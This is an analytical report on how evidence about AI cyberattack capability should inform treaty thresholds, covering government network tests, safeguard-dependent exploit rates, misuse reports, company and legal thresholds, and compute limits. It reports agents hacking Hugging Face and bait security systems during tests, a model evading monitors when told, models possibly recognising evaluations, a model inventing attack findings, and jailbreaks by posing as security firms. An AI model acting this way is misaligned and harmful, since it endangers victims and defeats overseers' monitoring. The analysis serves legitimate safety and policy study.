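There is more outside evidence about cyberattacks than about AI research, because government testers run models against simulated networks and real attackers have used released products against real victims. These sources seem to disagree about how dangerous the models are. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a model had taken over a simulated company network. In September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra could break into many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Yet an ordinary customer who asks Astra for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) will almost never get one.

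### A simulated attack on an undefended network

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model had completed before April 2025. Each challenge tests a single skill, while a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many computers. AISI therefore also built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours.

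Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The gap is 0.30, and the threshold for a real difference is:

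1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/10 + 0.6 × 0.4/10) ≈ 0.42

So the improvement on this network could be luck. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the systems that control industrial equipment, gives better evidence of progress. The first version of the model never completed it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had warned against reading much into the earlier failure, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test was weak evidence of its skill with industrial systems.

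AISI told Mythos Preview to attack the network and gave it access. The network had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concludes that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone has gained access to them, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Even moderately good defenders could make a big difference. Suppose they have a 5% chance of catching the attack at each of the 32 steps, and that they stop it as soon as they catch it. A 30% success rate would then fall to:

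0.30 × 0.95³² ≈ 0.06

The 5% is invented, and a model instructed to avoid alerts might act more carefully. AISI's figure could also be too low for attackers with more money, because each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and performance was still improving at that limit.

### One model with two levels of access

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them on its own. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version reviews code and writes patches but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw can be exploited.

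OpenAI gives verified security professionals wider access through its Daybreak Blue program. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares how often the models complete two kinds of task with and without this access.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, default access | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, default access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
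| Simulating attacks to test defenses | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra's rate of creating exploits rises from 2.4% to 92% when OpenAI loosens the safeguards. The Critical rating and the refusals can both be accurate, because the rating describes what the model can do when the safeguards allow it and the refusals describe what an ordinary customer gets. On default access, Astra creates fewer exploits than Sol even though it is much better at hacking, so the released product should not be used to compare abilities.

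The same pattern appears on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models turn known flaws in a browser component into exploits. Astra scored 100% with Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI left the safeguards on and tried previously reported jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), none produced an exploit that counted. The 100% is probably inflated, because Astra had seen some old flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a version of the benchmark from 20 newer flaws, and Astra still did much better than Sol on it.

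The 2.4% figure comes from tests of whether safeguards get in the way of legitimate defensive work. It does not measure an attacker's chance of success, because a determined attacker would disguise the request and keep trying. OpenAI tested resistance to this more directly with adversarial prompts written by other AI models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts and Sol refused 59%. Those tests left out the classifiers that protect the public product, so some of the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse would probably fail in practice. Four outside firms found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. OpenAI then addressed these, but it expects that some will exist for any model of this kind.

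The rating itself is also disputed. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents, and deliberately offered no ideas. After 29 hours Astra had broken into the browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account. Irregular, an outside security lab, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

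The two teams used different targets and conditions. For example, Irregular's test environment had no internet access, while OpenAI's experts allowed web searches. A verified success in one setup is also stronger evidence than a failure in another, as the section on scaffolds explains. But the rating refers to many hardened systems, and OpenAI describes its experts' successes against one browser and one operating system. OpenAI has sensibly withheld the names of both products because the flaws may still be unpatched, but outsiders therefore can't judge how typical the targets were. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release while it strengthened the safeguards, which gave it a reason not to set the rating too high, though a high rating also advertises the product as powerful.

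### What attackers did with released products

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. It calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it.

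Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. It mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen logins and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attack, whether to use the stolen logins and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes.

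Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic's safeguards also failed for a time. The operators pretended to work for legitimate security firms and divided the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Their sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect them, and it banned their accounts over the following ten days.

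The 80 to 90% is a share of the work, so it doesn't show how much the group gained from using AI. The share of code that Claude writes at Anthropic has the same weakness. A well-funded state group might have broken into some of these organizations without AI. Anthropic based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but it hasn't published the logs others would need to check it. The number of successful break-ins, "a handful" out of 30, doesn't measure what Claude could do either, because good defenses, invented findings and the bans could all have kept it down.

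The campaign is also a poor guide to newer models. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, they would have nearly tripled between the campaign and AISI's April test, and AISI says Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend.

Other companies' reports from the same period sound less alarming. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published a month before Anthropic's report, says that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain new offensive abilities from the company's models. In one of its cases, also described in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), Russian-speaking criminals used ChatGPT to develop and refine familiar kinds of malware. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's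 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) likewise describes productivity gains in scouting, deceiving people and writing malware.

Anthropic called GTG-1002 a "fundamental shift", but its account is closer to OpenAI's than that phrase suggests. The group used mostly old methods and relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available hacking tools. The new element was how little of the work people did. Still, OpenAI's remark shouldn't be generalized to all attackers. Google has reported its first case of an attacker with a zero-day exploit (one for a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that Google believes the attacker developed with AI. Google's early discovery of the exploit may have prevented its use in a large attack.

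Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes smaller groups using similar methods. One group that included two Chinese undergraduates targeted about 50 organizations, and one of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in a month. In another case, criminals stole login tokens for more than 40 organizations' cloud accounts in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

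Anthropic says these cases are not typical and that it chose them because they were notable. It uses the word "uplift" for its judgment of how much AI added to an attack's speed, scale and depth. That judgment is an informed opinion and should carry less weight than the result of an uplift trial.

### When nobody reports misuse

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos and Fable, the most capable models it covers. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, skeptics have also argued from an absence of harm. They point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch.

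A lack of reports of misuse can mean that the model is too weak to help attackers, that safeguards stop them, that nobody detects the misuse or that attackers aren't interested. For Mythos, AISI's results make weakness an unlikely explanation. Anthropic credits its safeguards, which is plausible. Lack of interest seems less likely, since one criminal group tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model in more than a dozen ways. Poor detection is harder to rule out, because some attackers in Anthropic's report used access keys stolen from paying customers, which made their activity look like those customers' own.

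The value of silence depends on how likely someone would be to detect and report misuse. Let q be the probability of serious misuse before anyone looks at the reports, and let d be the probability that a report would appear if misuse were happening. If there are no false reports, then:

P(misuse, given no reports) = q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q)

Suppose an official starts with q at 50%. If detection is good (d = 0.9), silence should lower her estimate a great deal:

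0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 9%

If detection is poor (d = 0.1), silence should hardly change it:

0.45 / 0.95 ≈ 47%

A lack of misuse reports is stronger evidence against many attacks than against a few. If a company has a 10% chance of detecting each of 30 independent campaigns, its chance of missing all of them is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. But if all 30 groups use stolen keys to hide in the same way, a company that misses one may miss them all.

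Counts of misuse include only the cases that were detected. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If it catches 90% of such accounts, there were about 920 in total, and if it catches 10%, there were more than 8,000. A rise in the count from one year to the next could mean more misuse or better detection.

An adjudicator should therefore ask for an estimate of d. A company could get one by having outside testers pose as attackers on its live service without warning the monitoring team, then counting how many the team catches. OpenAI tests its monitors on suspicious conversations from real users, cases from past investigations and invented examples. These tests are useful, but they mostly measure how well the monitors catch known kinds of misuse.

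Investigations that start with the victims provide a separate check. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* draws on both activity in Gemini and the work of Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Such investigators can find an attack whichever company's model the attacker used, but they may not be able to tell that AI was involved. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages, so each AI developer may see only part of an operation.

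The skeptics' argument about GPT-5.5 is different because a cyber catastrophe would be hard to miss. The lack of reports is therefore strong evidence that none has happened, but weak evidence about what the model can do. If a highly capable model had a 5% chance of leading to a catastrophe in its first few months, getting through those months without one should lower the estimated probability that the model is highly capable from 50% to only about 49%.

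### Threats that bypass the public safeguards

A test of the released product is good evidence about attackers who use the public service. It is much weaker evidence about other attackers, who may never encounter the product's safeguards.

| Route | Safeguards in the way | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public service, including through stolen customer keys | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring and bans | Tests of the released product; misuse reports |
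| Vetted account, including one taken over by a criminal | A looser version of the same safeguards | Tests with vetted access |
| Open or stolen weights | Refusal training, which the holder can remove | Tests of a version that doesn't refuse |
| Developer's internal use | The company's own monitoring and isolation | Tests under internal conditions; incident reports |
| A state's own program | Whatever the state chooses | Usually nothing public |

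Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's classifiers or monitoring. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to 'Enhance All Stages' of Malicious Attacks*, a summary of a Google report from November 2025, mentions malware that uses Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with public weights. When an attacker runs such a model on a private computer, its developer can't monitor the conversations or ban the attacker's account. The value of d for the developer's own reports is then zero, so the absence of such misuse from those reports is not evidence that it didn't happen.

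A thief could train the model to stop refusing, so Astra's 2.4% figure is irrelevant to a treaty concerned with stolen weights. Even the 92% figure may mislead, because Daybreak Blue removes only some of the restrictions. In a separate test of broader cyber tasks that the program doesn't aim to allow, Astra fully completed just 3.5% of the requests. The best guide to the threat from stolen weights is a test of a version that doesn't refuse, with a strong scaffold.

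Developers run models internally before they release them and sometimes test them with safeguards off. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats this as a growing risk. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, isolated the model's work from other networks and set up monitors that alert people who can stop it. The public refusal rate doesn't measure how well these protections work, so a treaty that covers internal use would need to test them separately.

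### Ability and inclination

Most of these routes involve a person who wants to attack, but a model can also attack something without being asked. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a test called ExploitGym, which required them to turn known software flaws into exploits. OpenAI later tested the safeguards that its public products had at the time and believes they would have prevented the attack, which implies that they were not active during the test. The incident therefore shows that the agents could carry out such an attack and would do so under test conditions, but it is weaker evidence about the public products.

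OpenAI then used ExploitGym's hardest tasks to test whether models were inclined to attack. In a simulated environment, a model could work on its assigned task or try to break into the security systems around it, which served as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in in 56% of tests and Astra never did. A slightly updated version gave similar results. Sol tried in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%, so about 89% of its attempts succeeded.

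Nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for Astra, because it made no attempts. OpenAI's other tests suggest that it would succeed at least as often as Sol if it tried. So Astra, the newer model, is more able to attack but was less inclined to in this test. A treaty meant to address criminal misuse should give little weight to that lower inclination, since the criminals would be the ones deciding to attack. The model's own inclinations would then matter mainly when they led it to refuse, and the criminals would try to get around its refusals.

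For a treaty meant to address the risk of AI systems acting on their own, Astra's result is encouraging but limited. Even 300 tests without an attempt would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, and a popular model may carry out millions of tasks. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model from the same generation as Astra, also left the bait alone. Yet when OpenAI simulated its use on 50,319 internal coding tasks, automated checks flagged 42 for more serious misbehavior. The flagged behavior wasn't necessarily hacking, but it shows that a model can pass one test perfectly and still misbehave occasionally elsewhere.

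A model might also behave better because it recognizes a test. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider signs that the model recognized it was being evaluated. OpenAI had also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to. This is another result about ability and doesn't show that Astra is inclined to hide anything, but if a later version were, the monitors might miss it.

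## What existing and proposed thresholds ask to be shown

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. AISI had seen Anthropic's Mythos Preview take over a simulated network, but Anthropic had no comparable rating to give it because the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyberattacks. The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. An official who ranked the two models by their ratings would therefore be comparing the companies' policies rather than the models' capabilities.

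METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies and identifies capability thresholds as a common element. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such policies served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Treaty drafters would probably start from the same wording.

### The companies' thresholds

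OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each type of risk. A model is High for biology if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention.

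Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) paraphrases the first test without "many" or "critical systems", which makes it sound much easier to meet. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*), but no replacement appears to be public.

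Anthropic's 2026 system cards call its two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers known kinds of weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

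Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together. A model reaches the critical level if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. In April 2026 the company added a lower level for harm that is significant but not severe.

### The laws

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Developers define their own measurable tiers for each risk, based on what a model can do.

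California's SB 53 also lets large developers choose their own capability thresholds, but it defines the catastrophe those thresholds must address. That catastrophe is a single incident in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows the Californian law.

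| Threshold | System | Person | Safeguards | Task and outcome | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High for biology | Model with the best available scaffold | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tests use a version that almost never refuses | Creating a known threat | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical for cybersecurity | Model with tools | None | As above | Exploits for many hardened critical systems, or new kinds of attack | Open |
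| Anthropic, CB-1 | Scaffold open | People with basic technical backgrounds | Assessed separately | Making or obtaining a known kind of weapon and using it | Open |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Scaffold open | Well-funded team with recent PhDs | Assessed separately | A new weapon, from design to use | A world-leading specialist, with AI no better than in 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, weapons uplift | Model with a suitable scaffold | Actors with low to medium resources | Absent | Additional expected harm at a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
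| EU code, weapons risk | Model at its strongest realistic setting | Malicious actors; skill open | Assessed separately | Easier or more damaging attacks | Open |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Open | Assessed by the developer | Over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Information available without AI |

### Who receives the help

OpenAI's "novice" has a "basic relevant technical background", which is more than the word suggests. Most of the ten people who took the written tests in the computer-based virology trial would not qualify, because they came from fields such as English and film. The biology undergraduates in the laboratory trial would fit better. Google DeepMind defines its actors by resources instead of skill, so a rich amateur and a virologist with no money would both be hard to place.

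CB-2 depends on whether a model can replace a specialist, and an ordinary uplift trial would not settle that. Suppose a team's plan scores 20 points without help, 50 with a model and 80 with a world-leading specialist. The model adds 30 points, a large uplift, but the team still scores 30 points less than it would with the specialist. A model could therefore help well-funded attackers a great deal without crossing CB-2.

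The same result might have crossed an older threshold. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons work of moderately resourced state programs. It last revised the threshold for new weapons in May 2026, to fit the threat more closely. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026, so any claim that a model did or did not cross one of its thresholds needs a date.

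The thresholds also differ in how much harm they require. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while California starts at 51 casualties. Google DeepMind's wording adds a further difficulty, because expected harm depends on how many people try. If n people attempt an attack, the model raises each one's chance of success by u, and a successful attack kills H people, then:

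additional expected deaths = n × u × H

In a made-up example with 100 attempts, an uplift (u) of one percentage point and 5,000 deaths per attack, the result is 5,000. With two attempts, it is 100. A trial can estimate only u, so two states could accept the same trial and still disagree about whether a model had reached this level.

### Whether safeguards count

All three companies assess what a model can do separately from what its users can get it to do. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, using the best scaffolds available, and then decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Google DeepMind likewise defines its critical levels "absent mitigation measures".

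A treaty that simply prohibited "dangerous models" would leave open whether safeguards count, so the drafters have to choose between limiting capability and limiting the risk that remains after safeguards. A limit on capability suits threats such as stolen weights. A limit on remaining risk would let states keep a useful model that they can protect, but inspectors would have to retest the protections whenever the developer changed them.

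Other companies' products can affect the second decision too. OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously, announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do. This makes sense for a single company, since withholding a model does little good if attackers can use another. Under a treaty, though, every state could cite someone else's model to justify weaker safeguards, and the standard would fall to that of the least careful developer.

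### Which year's tools to compare with

The choice of baseline alone can determine the result. In an invented example, 4% of novices complete a task with the tools of 2021, 10% with everything available today, and 12% when they also have a new model. The model's uplift is eight percentage points over the 2021 baseline and two over today's.

A baseline that includes today's tools shows what one more release would add, which is what a company should measure when deciding whether to launch a product. But if each of ten releases adds two percentage points to the success rate, none will look important, even though together they add 20. A baseline fixed in 2021 captures that total, but it can also attribute the effect of older models to the newest one, which may have added very little.

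A fixed baseline is also harder to test. Researchers cannot give a control group the internet of 2021, and ordinary web searches now return AI-written answers unless someone blocks them. Google DeepMind's baseline, a world without generative AI, has the same problem. California's law partly sets a baseline by excluding harm from information that people could find in a similar form without an AI model, but a model may also help by explaining such information or noticing a mistake. CB-1 has no stated baseline, so Anthropic's staff have to choose one each time they apply it.

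Thresholds for automated research compare AI progress with earlier progress. Anthropic's requires the pace to double, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the company counts a doubling that it "observe[s] or expect[s]". A model that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost would also cross the threshold. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or a pace five times that of 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's acceleration level requires only that progress has accelerated "substantially" from historical rates, which is open to interpretation.

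Even "double" needs care. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Two such years in one would give:

9 × 9 = 81

A company whose yearly gain rose from ninefold to eighteenfold would not have doubled its pace in this sense. In July 2026 Anthropic also clarified that the threshold does not apply if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. A state concerned about how much research AI was doing, regardless of the pace of progress, could not rely on this definition.

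### Treaties

No treaty in force appears to set a threshold for AI capabilities. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention ban weapons however people make them, so they already cover using a chatbot to build one. But they limit conduct, so a model's ability to help with a weapon doesn't breach either treaty. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no capability limit.

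Several groups have proposed stricter agreements. The most detailed is a 2025 draft by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The draft mainly limits computing power. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and cap further training of existing models at a lower level. They would also keep all but very small groups of AI chips in monitored facilities and restrict research that would make the limits easier to evade. Disputes would go to bodies set up under the agreement.

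*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit certain conduct and abilities, such as building AI systems that improve other AI systems or that can escape from their environment. It would use computing limits to help enforce these prohibitions, and an international tribunal would settle disputes. The tribunal's judges would need test evidence of the kind described in earlier sections to decide whether a system can escape.

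The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, came closest to pure capability limits in a 2024 statement from Beijing. It proposed that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The statement didn't specify who would decide whether a system had crossed these lines. "Substantially increase" also raises the same questions about people and baselines as the company thresholds do.

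Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants national laws that would let regulators block the training or release of a model, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. That would take the decision away from the developer. Amodei and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer now make the final judgment on the company's risk reports, and OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of its safety group. Anthropic itself concludes in its policy that third parties should ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate.

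OpenAI has proposed that developers prove their safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, as РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports. It suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to each of the N words that actually came next, then:

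perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in 20 would have a perplexity of 20, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. Measuring perplexity takes few resources and involves no human user. But it describes the model without a scaffold, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show that a scaffold can greatly change what the same model achieves. OpenAI accepts that such measures don't guarantee that people can control a model, and it wants developers to show first that they can monitor the model's behavior.

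### Limits on computing power

A limit on computing power avoids most of the difficulties with the five particulars because it doesn't depend on who uses the model, which safeguards are on or what the control group could look up. Officials can also apply it before training starts, whereas a capability test needs an at least partly trained model, which someone might already have stolen.

For ordinary language models, a standard estimate of the number of operations in training is six times the number of parameters, or weights, times the number of tokens in the training text. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

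6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

MIRI's draft would ban this training run, although the run would fall below the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and far below California's 10²⁶. The three thresholds differ so much because MIRI wants to stop development, while the two laws use computing power to decide which developers have extra duties.

Large training runs are also hard to hide. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 29,000 chip-days, which is about a month on a thousand chips or five years on 16. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on large groups of chips, since these use a lot of power and the chips come from few manufacturers. They would still have to check what the chips were doing, but they wouldn't need to agree on what counts as a novice.

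The main argument against such limits is that computing power is only a proxy for danger, and a proxy that gets worse with time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of 100 in a little over four years:

ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2

If algorithms became 100 times more efficient, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁴. States would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more harmless projects. MIRI proposes restricting efficiency research as well, but that restriction is much harder to verify because a few people can do the research with ordinary computers.

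A small model trained on biological data may also be more dangerous in its field than a much larger chatbot. Developers can improve a finished model by training it further, letting it work longer on each problem or giving it a better scaffold, and the last two add nothing to its training total. People can also disagree about what to count, such as whether a small model's total should include the training of a large model whose answers it was trained on.

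Computing power works better as a reason to test a model than as a measure of what it can do. Anthropic used it this way in its October 2024 policy, which called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated improvements. A strict computing limit is easier to defend in a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence, because the drafters would accept banning many safe models to stop a few dangerous ones. It would work poorly in a treaty on biological weapons, because it would miss small specialist models and catch large ones with no dangerous knowledge.

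### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

In August 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the company said it could not rule out that level. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI described this as a preliminary assessment, not a classification. The statement meant that the evidence was too weak to show that Astra was below Critical, which is a much smaller claim than that Astra has Critical-level capabilities.

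Developers have built this caution into their policies in different ways. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in 2025, the company could release a model with its existing safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. Otherwise, it needed stronger safeguards. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for stealth and situational awareness when, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control.

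The phrase changes who benefits from weak evidence. Let the threshold be an uplift of τ, and let a trial give a 95% interval from L to U. There are three possible results:

- If L > τ, the trial shows that the model is over the threshold.
- If U < τ, the trial rules this out.
- If L ≤ τ ≤ U, the trial does neither.

Suppose τ is 10 percentage points, and in a trial with 100 people per group, 10% succeed without the model and 14% succeed with it. The interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 13 points, so the trial can't establish whether the true difference is above or below τ. The developer could continue under a treaty that required proof of danger, but would face restrictions under one that required it to rule danger out. With 1,000 people per group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 1 to 7 points, and the model would pass under either rule.

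Requiring developers to rule out danger gives them a reason to pay for good trials. That is a strong argument for the requirement where a mistake could be catastrophic, but a model that gives no help can fail it by chance. With 100 people per group and a 10% success rate, a trial of such a model would fail to show that its effect is below the 10-point threshold about one time in three.

Larger trials reduce that error, but they can't remove the doubt about whether testers found the model's full ability. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get from a model. Taken literally, this means no test could rule out a capability. The companies therefore leave a margin. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, so staff look more closely before a model reaches them. If a model deliberately underperforms in tests, OpenAI plans either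 to find a way around this or to assume a cautious upper bound for the model's true ability. But nobody knows how wide such margins should be. Anthropic once required a sixfold buffer and dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to support one.

The judgment also gets harder as models improve. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a sabotage risk report on the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, even one that had not crossed the threshold.

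So far, companies have mostly used "cannot rule out" to justify extra voluntary precautions that they could later relax. A treaty would attach legal consequences to the phrase, and a developer that expected a ban might stop using it. States could reduce that incentive by starting with modest consequences, such as stronger safeguards and a deadline for better tests, and reserving a ban for models that fail those tests or whose developers refuse to run them. They would also need someone other than the developer to decide when the doubt had lasted too long.

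## Hormones, apples and glyphosate: earlier disputes over evidence about a different risk

International adjudicators have had to decide whether sound evidence of one danger counts as evidence of another. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a country may restrict imports to protect health or crops, but it must base the restriction on a risk assessment. The WTO's Appellate Body applied this rule to hormones in beef in 1998 and to apples in 2003. Both times the restricting government lost, partly because its evidence was too general. Scientific agencies have also disagreed about the weedkiller glyphosate since 2015, and none can overrule the others.

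### Hormones in beef

The European Communities, as the EU was then called at the WTO, banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The United States and Canada challenged the ban. For food, the WTO's agreement on health measures defines a risk assessment as an evaluation of the potential for harm from additives, contaminants and similar substances in what people or animals eat.

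To defend the ban, the Europeans relied heavily on 1987 monographs by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO). In *EC – Hormones* (1998), the WTO Appellate Body accepted that these and similar studies showed "a general risk of cancer" from the hormones. But it found that the studies, though relevant, were not "sufficiently specific to the case at hand", because they had not examined the residues left in meat from treated cattle.

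Other reports had looked at the residues in meat, and most, if not all, concluded that five of the hormones were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. The panel's scientific advisers saw no contradiction, since two of these reports had taken the IARC data into account. A hormone can cause cancer at some dose and still be harmless in the amounts found in meat.

One adviser, Dr. Lucier, did estimate the risk from the meat. Of every million women, he said, about 110,000 would get breast cancer, and one of those cases would come from eating meat from cattle treated with estrogens as prescribed. The Appellate Body gave this little weight because he had not based it on his own research into residues, and the specific studies pointed the other way. It noted that, if he was right, up to 371 people in the EU's population of 371 million might get cancer. (His estimate was for women, so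 about half that number would be closer.)

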